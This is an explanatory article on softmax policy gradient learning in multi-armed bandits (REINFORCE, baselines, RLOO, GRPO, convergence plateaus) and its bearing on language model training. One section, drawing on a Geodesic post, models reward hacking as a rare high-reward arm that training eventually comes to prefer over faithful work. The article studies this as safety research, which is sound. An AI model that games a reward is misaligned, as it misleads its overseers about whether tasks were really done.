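# Toy models of policy gradient learning: multi-armed bandits and how probability concentrates

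## The bandit, the softmax policy and the policy gradient

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. On each round the learner pulls one arm and receives a numerical reward, which may vary from one pull to the next. Each arm has a fixed average reward, but the learner does not know these averages at the start and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of several machines with different payouts has to find the good ones while paying for every try. A doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series of similar patients faces much the same problem.

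Bandits are the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than examples of correct behaviour. In the general case, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next, as a move does in chess. In a bandit, only what the learner knows about the arms carries over from one round to the next.

A learner can choose between arms in many ways. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to arms that the learner has seldom tried. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over what each arm might be worth and chooses by drawing from it. Policy gradient methods store only a tendency to choose each arm, and after each reward they shift those tendencies a little in the direction that should raise the expected reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that the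 bandit version has no separate mechanism for exploration and combines easily with deep neural networks, where bonuses and posterior distributions are hard to compute. Developers use policy gradients to train large language models on human preferences and on automatically graded problems in mathematics and programming. Nobody can follow an update by hand through billions of parameters, but an update for three arms can be worked out in a few lines.

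### The softmax policy and its gradient

A softmax policy gives each arm a an adjustable number θ(a), its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_c exp(θ(c))

The sum runs over all arms c. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits. An arm whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. As long as the logits are finite, every arm has a positive probability.

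Write r(a) for the average reward of arm a. The average reward of the policy as a whole is then

V = Σ_a π(a) r(a)

and the learner's aim is to make V large. Gradient ascent does this by asking how V responds to a small change in each logit and moving each logit in proportion to the answer. The calculation is easiest through logarithms. Since log π(c) = θ(c) − log Σ_d exp(θ(d)), its derivative with respect to θ(a) is

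∂ log π(c) / ∂θ(a) = 1[c = a] − π(a)

where 1[c = a] stands for 1 if c and a are the same arm and for 0 otherwise. The derivative of π(c) itself is π(c) times this expression, and so

∂V/∂θ(a) = Σ_c r(c) π(c) (1[c = a] − π(a)) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) V = π(a) (r(a) − V)

The gradient for an arm's logit is the arm's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The gradient is therefore positive for arms that are better than average and negative for those that are worse, and it sums to zero over all arms. Because of the factor π(a), even an excellent arm gets a tiny update if its probability is tiny. With only two arms, the gradient for the better one is π(1 − π)Δ, where π is its probability and Δ is the gap between the two rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025), which proves that the sampled version of the method converges for any constant learning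 rate, writes the expected change in this form. The expression is zero when π is 0 or 1. More generally, as Mei and colleagues observe, every policy that puts all its probability on one arm has zero gradient, whether that arm is the best or the worst.

Suppose three arms have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learning rate η is 1. All logits start at 0, so each arm has probability ⅓ and V is 0.5. The push on the best arm is ⅓ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.167, the push on the middle arm is ⅓ × 0 = 0, and the push on the worst is −0.167. Adding the pushes to the logits and applying the softmax formula again gives the new policy.

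| Arm | Reward | Logit before | Probability before | Push | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | +0.167 | 0.167 | 0.390 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.330 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.280 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.555. The middle arm's logit has not moved, but its probability has fallen slightly because it also depends on the other logits. A second update goes further in the same direction. The middle arm's reward is still 0.5, which is now below the policy's average, so its advantage is negative and its logit falls by 0.018. The probabilities are then 0.452, 0.316 and 0.233. An arm's logit can therefore rise early on and fall later even if its reward stays the same, because its advantage is measured against the policy's average reward, which keeps rising.

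### REINFORCE and the baseline

The exact gradient requires the true average reward of every arm, which is just what the learner lacks. The way round this is to write the gradient as an average over the policy's own choices. Because the derivative of π(c) equals π(c) times the derivative of log π(c),

∂V/∂θ(a) = Σ_c π(c) r(c) ∂ log π(c)/∂θ(a)

The right-hand side weights each arm by the probability with which the policy draws it. A learner can therefore draw one arm c from the policy, collect a reward R, and use R × (1[c = a] − π(a)) as an estimate of the gradient for each logit θ(a). Any single estimate may be far off, but the average over many draws is exact. In terms of the logits the update reads:

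- for the arm drawn, add η R (1 − π(c)) to θ(c);
- for every other arm, subtract η R π(a) from θ(a).

This is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) defined in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for neural networks whose units produce their outputs at random. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it equals the learning rate times that gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. His simplest example, a single unit with two possible outputs and no input, is a two-armed bandit. Sutton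 and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning calls the algorithm for any number of arms the gradient bandit algorithm, and *Small steps no more* notes that it coincides with REINFORCE when decisions matter for only one step.

The textbook version subtracts the running average of past rewards before each update, and most practical versions subtract something similar. With a baseline b the estimate becomes (R − b)(1[c = a] − π(a)). The extra term contributes, on average over the arm drawn,

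−b Σ_c π(c) (1[c = a] − π(a)) = −b (π(a) − π(a)) = 0

because the probabilities sum to one. The average update is the same with b = 0, b = 0.5 or b = 1000. The one condition is that b must not depend on which arm the learner has just drawn; otherwise b cannot come out in front of the sum. Williams states this as a requirement that the baseline be conditionally independent of the unit's output.

The three-armed example shows the cancellation. Each row below is for one arm the learner could draw from the uniform starting policy, and lists the resulting changes to the logits of the best, middle and worst arms, in that order.

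| Arm drawn | Reward | Changes with b = 0 | Changes with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | +0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | +0.333, −0.167, −0.167 |
| Middle | 0.5 | −0.167, +0.333, −0.167 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Worst | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.167, +0.167, −0.333 |
| Average of the three | | +0.167, 0, −0.167 | +0.167, 0, −0.167 |

The average update equals the exact gradient with or without the baseline, but the individual updates differ, so a single run can turn out differently. Without a baseline, drawing the worst arm changes nothing, and drawing the middle arm raises its probability because its reward is positive. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing the worst arm lowers its probability, and drawing the middle arm changes nothing. The baseline reduces the variance of the update, summed over the three logits, by a factor of four, from 0.222 to 0.056.

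### One prompt as a bandit

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token. For a fixed prompt, the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers are the arms of a bandit, and the reward is the grade an answer receives once it is finished. This grade is either a score from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human preferences, or a 1 or 0 from an automatic checker.

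In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for treating language model training this way. The standard method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), models each token as a separate action and each unfinished answer as a state. They argued that this structure adds little when only the finished answer earns a grade. In their tests on Llama and Pythia models, using one dialogue dataset and one summary dataset, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and treating the whole answer as one action did not reduce performance. The answers were short and scored by reward models, so the result is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning or tasks in which a model uses tools before finishing its answer.

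The update carries over to answers made of several tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update for the whole answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, each multiplied by the same advantage. Williams had already covered this case by extending REINFORCE to episodes of several steps with one reward at the end. He showed that summing the eligibilities over the steps still gives an update that follows the gradient on average.

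If every distinct string counts as an arm, the number of arms is astronomical. But Ahmadian and colleagues stress that a pretrained model, given a prompt, puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so only a small part of the possible answers is at all likely to appear. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) groups the answers to one prompt into recurring ways of reasoning, some correct and some incorrect, and treats each group as an arm. An arm can then stand for "solves the equation by substitution" as well as for one exact text. Some arms therefore start out common and others very rare, and a language model hardly ever begins training with the equal probabilities of the example above.

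The analogy leaves out that a network's answers share parameters, so an update on one arm also changes the logits of others, which a true bandit keeps separate. The model also builds its answers token by token, so changing the probability of an opening affects every answer that starts with it. And training covers many prompts at once, which makes the full problem a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a situation before it chooses, and an update for one prompt changes the policy on the others.

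### Group-relative updates: RLOO and GRPO

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, an additional network that estimates the expected reward. The critic takes up memory and has to be trained. Sampling several answers to the same prompt provides a baseline without a critic, because each answer's reward can be compared with the rewards of the others.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws K answers from the current policy and compares each with the average of the rest. With rewards r₁, …, r_K, the advantage of answer i is

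A_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

and the update is the average of A_i ∇ log π(answer i) over the K answers. The other answers are independent draws, so the baseline does not depend on answer i and the condition for an unbiased update holds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which also treats the language model as a contextual bandit with the whole sequence as one action, uses RLOO for this combination of lower variance and no bias. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that methods of this kind need less memory than PPO because they do without a critic.

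The mean of the whole group includes the answer's own reward, so using it as the baseline breaks the condition, but the effect is small. If r̄ is the mean of all K rewards, the RLOO advantage equals K/(K − 1) × (r_i − r̄). Using r̄ as the baseline therefore multiplies the average update by (K − 1)/K, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) starts from this group mean and then also divides by the group's standard deviation:

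A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it in this form and notes that it needs no critic, which is typically as large as the model being trained. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

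The division matters more than it may seem. Suppose the learner draws eight answers and a checker grades each one 1 or 0.

| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO advantage, correct / incorrect | GRPO advantage, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

If all eight answers receive the same grade, neither method changes the policy, because there is nothing to compare. (The standard deviation in GRPO is then zero, so implementations such as that of Rad and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.) Otherwise, GRPO enlarges the update most when one grade is rare. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO in effect divides the exact gradient by that number. This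 multiplies the gradient by 2 when p is 0.5 and by about 10 when p is 0.01.

Developers often make several updates on one batch of answers. From the second update on, the answers come from an older policy, so training is off-policy. Full GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. It also clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so that an answer stops pushing the policy in the direction of its advantage once the ratio passes the limit. On the first update the ratio is 1, and GRPO reduces to REINFORCE with standardised advantages. Implementations vary; for example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) computes the ratio for each token and averages over the length of the answer, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* writes it for the answer as a whole.

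### KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

Many training objectives include a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The learner then maximises V − β KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, since a model that optimises a reward model without it loses coherence, and they subtract the cost from each answer's reward. GRPO as a rule puts the cost directly into the training loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Some recent work drops it altogether: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, where the grades come from a rule-based verifier, is an example.

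Entropy, −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one arm has all the probability and greatest when all arms are equally likely. In the three-armed example, the first update lowers entropy from 1.099 to 1.089, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.009, so by either measure one step changes the policy little.

The last quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one prompt with success probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right one time in ten has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@10 of 0.65. When answers are graded 1 or 0, pass@1 equals the average reward V. Averaged over several prompts, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers each of two prompts correctly half the time, and training raises its success probability to 1 on the first but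 lowers it to 0.1 on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while average pass@10 falls from 0.999 to 0.83.

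## Exact gradients and a best arm that starts out rare

With exact gradients, each update is calculated from the current probabilities and the true average rewards, without random sampling. If learning is slow, the update rule is therefore the cause. The simplest case has two arms, and its learning curve has an exact formula.

### Two arms

Let π be the probability of the better arm, Δ the gap between the two rewards, and z the logit of the better arm minus the logit of the worse one. Then π = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and z = 0 means that both arms have probability ½. Each update raises the better arm's logit by ηπ(1 − π)Δ and lowers the other by the same amount, so z grows by twice that. If the learning rate is small, the steps merge into a smooth curve in the variable t = η × steps, which serves as a measure of training time:

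dz/dt = 2π(1 − π)Δ

The factor 2π(1 − π) equals 1/(1 + cosh z), where cosh z = (exp(z) + exp(−z))/2. Moving it to the other side gives (1 + cosh z) dz = Δ dt. Integrating from an even start, with z = 0 at t = 0, gives

z + sinh z = Δt

where sinh z = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2.

The better arm has probability 0.9 when z = log 9 = 2.20. There sinh z is 4.44, so the time is 6.6/Δ. Reaching probability 0.99 takes 54/Δ, and reaching 0.999 takes 506/Δ. After the early part of training, each tenfold cut in the worse arm's probability takes about ten times as much training. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, reaching 0.99 takes about 5,400 steps.

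The curve is symmetric about z = 0, so the same numbers apply to a better arm that starts out rare. Its probability takes 54/Δ to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, where the two arms are equally likely, and another 54/Δ to reach 0.99. Starting from 0.001, it takes 506/Δ to reach 0.5.

Learning slows at the two ends for different reasons. When the better arm is rare, its advantage is almost the whole gap Δ, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by a tiny π. When the better arm is common, π is close to 1 but the advantage has nearly vanished, because the policy's average reward V has almost caught up with the reward of the better arm. The effect on the probability itself is stronger still, since a change in z moves π by a further factor of π(1 − π):

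dπ/dt = 2π²(1 − π)²Δ

A rare arm's probability thus enters squared, once in the gradient and once in the softmax formula that turns logits into probabilities.

Late in training, sinh z is close to exp(z)/2 and far larger than z, so 1 − π is close to 1/(2Δt). The shortfall in reward, Δ(1 − π), is then about 1/(2t). The gap Δ cancels because a smaller gap slows learning but also reduces the reward lost on each wrong choice.

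Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this 1/t decline holds for any number of arms K, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5. From a uniform start, the shortfall after n steps is at most 5K²/n. They also proved that, for any learning rate up to 1, the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6n), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best arms, so a better proof could improve only the constants, not the 1/n rate. For two arms at their learning rate, the actual shortfall is about 1.25/n, well inside the bounds.

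When the starting policy is not uniform, the upper bound is proportional to 1/(c²n), where c is the lowest probability of the best arm at any point in the run. If c is 0.001, the constant factor 1/c² is a million, so a guarantee that the learner converges at rate 1/n is of little use for a run of realistic length.

### The natural gradient

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient measures it by how far the probabilities move, and it corrects the ordinary gradient with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy is to each logit. For a softmax policy over separate arms, this correction cancels the factor π(a). The update becomes

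add η (r(a) − V) to θ(a)

and since V is the same for every arm, adding η r(a) gives the same policy. With two arms, z now grows by exactly Δ per unit of time, however rare the better arm is. From an even start it reaches 0.99 at 4.6/Δ, compared with 54/Δ for the ordinary gradient.

Later in 2020, Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, pointed out that deleting π(a) from the softmax gradient multiplies each arm's probability by exp(η r(a)) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the update known as mirror descent with a KL penalty. In continuous time it reads

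dπ(a)/dt = π(a) (r(a) − V)

which is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. There π(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a, r(a) is the fitness of that type, and V is the mean fitness. A type with above-average fitness grows by the same percentage per generation whether it makes up 1% or 0.001% of the population. Under the ordinary policy gradient a rare arm does not have this protection. At a probability of 0.01, the better of two arms gains probability about 50 times more slowly than the replicator equation would have it.

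GRPO falls between the two rules because, with large groups and grades of 1 or 0, it in effect divides the exact gradient by √(π(1 − π)). The two-armed equation becomes dz/dt = 2√(π(1 − π)). Starting from even odds, the solution is 2 sinh(z/2) = t. The table compares the three rules when a correct answer is graded 1 and an incorrect answer 0, so Δ = 1.

| Time from ½ to a probability of | Exact gradient | Divided by the standard deviation | Natural gradient |
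|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 31.6 | 6.9 |

Read in reverse, the table gives the time an answer needs to rise from a probability of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 to ½. If π is the starting probability, this time grows in proportion to 1/π under the exact gradient, to 1/√π with GRPO's division and only to log(1/π) under the natural gradient. The natural gradient's advantage is hard to achieve in practice. A learner that sees an arm's reward only when it draws that arm would have to divide by the arm's probability to remove the factor π(a), which makes the updates for a rare arm huge and erratic.

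### A hack that starts out rare

With two arms, the better one gains on the other at every step, however slowly, but a third arm can change that. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, gave an example in a 2026 post about reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without actually doing it. The model in the example can attempt the task faithfully, which succeeds on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average; hack, which always works and earns 1; or fail and earn 0.

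Geodesic Research suspects that long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most important source of misaligned behaviour, and that such behaviour may be hard to remove once learned. It therefore studies how far a model's state before reinforcement learning can keep the model from finding the behaviour at all. The example is relevant to this work because the bandit's starting probabilities correspond to that state.

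Suppose the policy starts out failing 70% of the time, succeeding faithfully 25% of the time, and hacking 5% of the time. A hack earns a reward of 1, a faithful success earns 0.8, and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.25.

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 0.05 | +0.75 | +0.0375 |
| Faithful work | 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.55 | +0.1375 |
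| Failure | 0 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Hacking has the largest advantage, but faithful work is five times as common, so it gets a push almost four times as large. Both gain probability at the expense of failure, while hacking falls further behind faithful work.

| Training time t | Hacking | Faithful work | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
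| 50 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

A developer who stops at t = 50 has a model that works faithfully 94% of the time. Between t = 50 and t = 100, the average reward rises by about 0.01, so someone watching the reward curve could reasonably conclude that training has finished. Hacking overtakes faithful work at about t = 146, and by t = 200 the model almost always hacks. At a learning rate of 0.01, those last two times correspond to about 14,600 and 20,000 steps.

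Under the natural gradient, the odds of hacking against faithful work would grow by a factor of exp(0.2t) from the beginning. Faithful work starts five times as common, so hacking would not overtake it until t = 8.

Geodesic plotted five exact-gradient runs, each with a different split of starting probability between hacking and faithful work. If the two start equally likely, the policy goes to hacking. If hacking starts out suppressed, the policy learns faithful work first, and the gradient then carries it along the edge of the diagram towards hacking. In the post's interactive version, Geodesic suggests choosing a start that favours faithful work and then increasing the number of updates, and the runs then turn sharply towards hacking. A favourable start therefore delays hacking in this model, though with sampled updates a few early hacks can end that delay.

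The example treats all tasks as one prompt, so its reward of 0.8 for faithful work is an average over tasks the model can solve, where faithful work earns 1, and tasks it cannot solve, where faithful work earns 0. If the policy could tell the two kinds apart, hacking would have no advantage on the solvable tasks, where it ties with faithful work, but would be the only way to earn reward on the unsolvable ones. Such a model might learn to hack quickly on hard tasks and keep working faithfully on easy ones. How far hacking then spread to the easy tasks would depend on what the network shares between the two kinds, which a bandit with separate logits cannot represent. Geodesic presents the toy model as an aid to intuition and says it does not prove that language models behave this way.

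### When the best arm starts to gain

Number the arms in order of reward, so that arm 1 is the best, and write Δ₁₂ for r(1) − r(2), and likewise for the other pairs. The best arm gains on the second when its push is larger:

π(1) (r(1) − V) > π(2) (r(2) − V)

If V is already above r(2), the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds automatically. Otherwise both arms are better than average, and the more common one can get the larger push in spite of its lower reward. Substituting for V and dividing by π(2)π(3) leaves a condition on the ratios of the probabilities:

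2Δ₁₂ × π(1)/π(3) + Δ₁₃ × π(1)/π(2) > Δ₂₃

For hacking, faithful work and failure, this becomes 0.4 × π(1)/π(3) + π(1)/π(2) > 0.8. At the starting point above, the left side is 0.23. With failure held at 0.70, hacking gains on faithful work from the first step only if hacking starts at 0.126 or more, which leaves at most 0.174 for faithful work. With equal probabilities the left side is 1.4, which is why Geodesic's run from that starting point moves toward hacking.

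Dropping the second term on the left gives the simpler test that Mei and colleagues used in their proof of the 1/t rate:

π(1)/π(3) ≥ Δ₂₃/(2Δ₁₂)

Any policy that passes this test also satisfies the full condition. The two tests agree near the corner where the second-best arm has nearly all the probability, because the dropped term is negligible there. In the example the threshold is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so once faithful work dominates, hacking starts to gain when it is about twice as common as failure. If the model were capable enough to earn 0.95 from faithful work, the threshold would be 9.5. A better honest alternative delays the hack, both because it raises the threshold and because the smaller gap slows everything afterwards.

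Mei and colleagues showed how much the speed of learning can depend on the starting probabilities. They set the rewards to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and gave the worst arm a starting probability of 0.94. In one run the best arm started at 0.05 and the middle arm at 0.01; in the other, the best arm started at 0.01 and the middle arm at 0.05. In the first run, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. In the second, it moved towards the middle arm and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The first start meets the condition above and the second does not, since the left side is 4.5 for the first and 0.18 for the second, against a required 0.8.

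### Why the exact gradient still reaches the best arm

None of these detours is permanent. Along the exact gradient the average reward never falls, because each logit moves in the direction that raises V:

dV/dt = Σ_a π(a)² (r(a) − V)² ≥ 0

V cannot rise above the best reward, so it must level off, and the pushes must shrink to zero as it does. The pushes are zero only where every arm with positive probability has a reward equal to V. If all the rewards are different, this happens only at the corners, where a single arm has all the probability.

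With three arms, the policy cannot settle on the wrong one. It cannot settle on the worst arm, because V starts above that arm's reward and never falls. Suppose it settled on the second-best arm. The best arm's reward is always above average, so its logit only rises. The second arm's probability could therefore approach 1 only if its own logit grew without limit. The updates to the three logits sum to zero, so their total stays fixed, and the worst arm's logit would have to fall without limit. The ratio π(1)/π(3) would then eventually exceed the threshold Δ₂₃/(2Δ₁₂). From then on, the best arm's probability would grow relative to the second arm's at every step, so the second arm's probability could not approach 1. This contradicts the assumption, so the policy must end at the best arm.

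The argument depends on the worst arm losing probability faster than the best arm does. While failures are common, they keep the average reward V below 0.8, which gives faithful work a positive advantage. Once failures are rare enough, V is close to 0.8 and faithful work has almost no advantage left, so the small but steady push on hacking is larger than the push on faithful work.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the best arm must start with a positive probability. A softmax policy guarantees this in theory, but a language model may give an answer a probability so small that no training run would ever draw it. Second, the learner must know the exact gradient, which includes a term that favors the best arm even at steps where a sampling learner would not have drawn it.

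### The plateau near a suboptimal arm

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* examines how long the detour can last. Mei and colleagues ran the exact gradient 20 times, for 30,000 steps each, on six-armed bandits with random rewards and random starting policies. Some runs closed in on the best arm quickly. Others stalled near a suboptimal arm, with the best arm's probability close to zero, and needed orders of magnitude more steps to raise that probability to 0.99. Mei and colleagues call the corners where runs stall "softmax gravity wells". One run can visit several of them in turn, with a flat stretch in the reward curve at each.

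To isolate the effect of the starting policy, they gave every arm except the best the same reward. The escape time was then inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. They also proved that, for any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies from which the exact gradient takes at least C/(Δπ(1)) steps to leave a suboptimal corner, where π(1) is the best arm's starting probability and C is a positive constant. This is consistent with the two-armed formula, in which a rare better arm takes a time of about 1/(2Δπ) to become as likely as the other arm. Larger learning rates and rescaled gradients did not solve the problem, even in simple bandits.

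A worse arm, which that experiment leaves out, makes the wait longer. While hacking is very rare, faithful work and failure behave like a two-armed bandit, and the logit for hacking hardly moves. The logit for faithful work rises by as much as the logit for failure falls, so the gap between them grows twice as fast as the gap between faithful work and hacking. The odds of hacking against faithful work therefore shrink in proportion to the square root of the odds of failure against faithful work, until hacking is about twice as common as failure. The lowest odds that hacking reaches are proportional to the square of its starting odds, so for a very rare hack, halving the starting odds roughly quadruples the wait rather than doubling it. Hacking started out less rare in the run tabulated above, where its odds fell from 0.20 to a low of 0.047 at about t = 39.

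This plateau is a defect of the method if the goal is for the best arm to win, but it provides a margin of safety if the highest-reward arm might be a hack. Its length depends on how rare that arm is at the start.

### Ways off the plateau

Because the factor π(a) causes the problem, Mei and colleagues replaced the softmax formula with an escort transform, which sets each probability proportional to |θ(a)|^p for some p ≥ 1. The gradient then contains π(a)^(1 − 1/p) instead of π(a). At p = 2 this is the square root of π(a), the same dependence that GRPO's division produces for rare correct answers, and at p = 1 the factor disappears. However, the guaranteed rate depends more heavily on the number of arms when p is small.

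With p = 2, the transform quickly found the best arm in random bandits with 10, 50 and 100 arms, where softmax was much slower. In another test, a small network was trained by policy gradient to name the digits in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The softmax version went through plateaus even when the starting policy was nearly uniform, while a version with p = 4 did not. That test used minibatches and shared parameters, so plateaus can also occur without exact gradients and separate logits. However, language models use softmax at every token, and changing the formula in a pretrained model would be a substantial change.

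In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) keep softmax but change the update. They trace the trap to arms that are worse than the current favourite, which pull the average reward down and so give the favourite a positive advantage it would not otherwise have. Arms better than the favourite raise the average and reduce that advantage. Mei and Osband prove that, under their update, these arms never hinder the best arm's escape from the corner.

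The update comes from Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*. It multiplies each arm's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1,

w(a) = σ((r(a) − V) × (−log π(a)) / τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), −log π(a) is the arm's surprisal, which is large for rare arms, and τ is a temperature. Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight". A rare arm with a positive advantage keeps nearly all its weight, and a rare arm with a negative advantage loses nearly all of it. As τ goes to zero, the weight becomes 1 for arms that are better than average and 0 for the rest.

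At t = 39 in the hacking example, hacking has probability 0.044, faithful work 0.933 and failure 0.023. Under the exact gradient, hacking and faithful work both get a push of 0.0092, so the odds between them do not change. Part of the push on faithful work comes from the failures, because lowering the probability of failure raises the other arms in proportion to the probability they already have. Without the contribution of failure, the push is +0.0084 on hacking and −0.0080 on faithful work, so hacking starts to take over at once. The gate favours the arm with the highest reward, and here it would use up the margin of safety sooner. It does not remove every detour, because at the original starting point, where faithful work has a real advantage, hacking would still become less likely relative to it.

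Mei and Osband bound the escape time for the zero-temperature version. Let j be the arm that dominates at the start, and let ε be the combined starting probability of all the others. If the policy is close enough to the corner and the best arm has at least its share ε/K, then it takes at most

(4K / (Δ₁ⱼ ε)) × log(π(j)/π(1))

for the best arm to draw level or for the policy to leave the neighbourhood of the corner, whichever comes first. They describe this bound as logarithmic in the initial odds. That is true of the last factor, but the 1/ε in front is large exactly when the policy is deep in the corner. With two arms ε is simply the probability of the better arm, and the bound is no shorter than the ordinary wait of 1/(2Δπ). The zero-temperature gate in fact slows the two-armed learner slightly, as it multiplies the growth of z by 1 − π. It removes the pull of worse arms and leaves the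 handicap of being rare.

Their simulations fit this reading. They used rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The starting logits were −1, 5 and 1, which put about 0.98 of the probability on the second arm (the paper gives 0.94). The escape time grew faster than 1/Δ with the ordinary gradient, and nearly in proportion to 1/Δ with the gate at a temperature of 1.

They also tested the method on MNIST. They first trained a network for 1 to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then trained it on rewards for 10,000 steps, with 100 runs for each setting. The longer the pretraining lasted, the higher the final error of the ordinary policy gradient, while the error of the gated version stayed flat. The theorems don't cover these runs, because they drew samples and shared parameters across images.

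Sharing parameters can also make the gate fail. In a counterexample by Mei and Osband, one parameter sets the probability p of the same action in two equally likely situations. The action earns +10 in the first and −100 in the second, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The best policy is p = 0, and the ordinary gradient reaches it. The zero-temperature gate drops the direct penalty in the second situation because that contribution has a negative advantage, and the learner settles at p = 1/11 with an average reward of about −4.1. Delight also fails as a guide for a rare action whose reward varies a great deal, as Osband (2026) found in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*.

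## Arms with equal rewards

The proof that the exact gradient reaches the best arm assumed that all rewards are different. If two arms tie for the top reward, the worse arms still lose their probability, but the proof does not show how the two best arms divide it. Ties are common in language model training. For example, a checker that grades the final answer to a maths problem gives the same reward to every method of reaching that answer.

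### Why a head start grows

Let arms 1 and 2 both have the top reward r*, and let arm 3 have a lower one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two good arms, L = log(π(1)/π(2)), is simply θ(1) − θ(2). Subtracting one logit's update from the other gives

dL/dt = π(1)(r* − V) − π(2)(r* − V) = (r* − V)(π(1) − π(2))

The first factor is positive as long as arm 3 has any probability, since V is then below r*. The second factor is positive whenever arm 1 is ahead. A lead therefore grows, and a bigger lead grows faster. Geodesic gives a short proof from this that the lead never disappears. L would have to fall to reach zero, and it cannot fall while it is positive. If the two arms start level, the second factor is zero and they stay level.

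The lead grows because of the factor π(a) in the gradient. The natural gradient lacks this factor and leaves the ratio between two tied arms unchanged, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales all the updates by the same factor, so the policy passes through the same probabilities as it would under the exact gradient, but faster.

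### How slowly it grows

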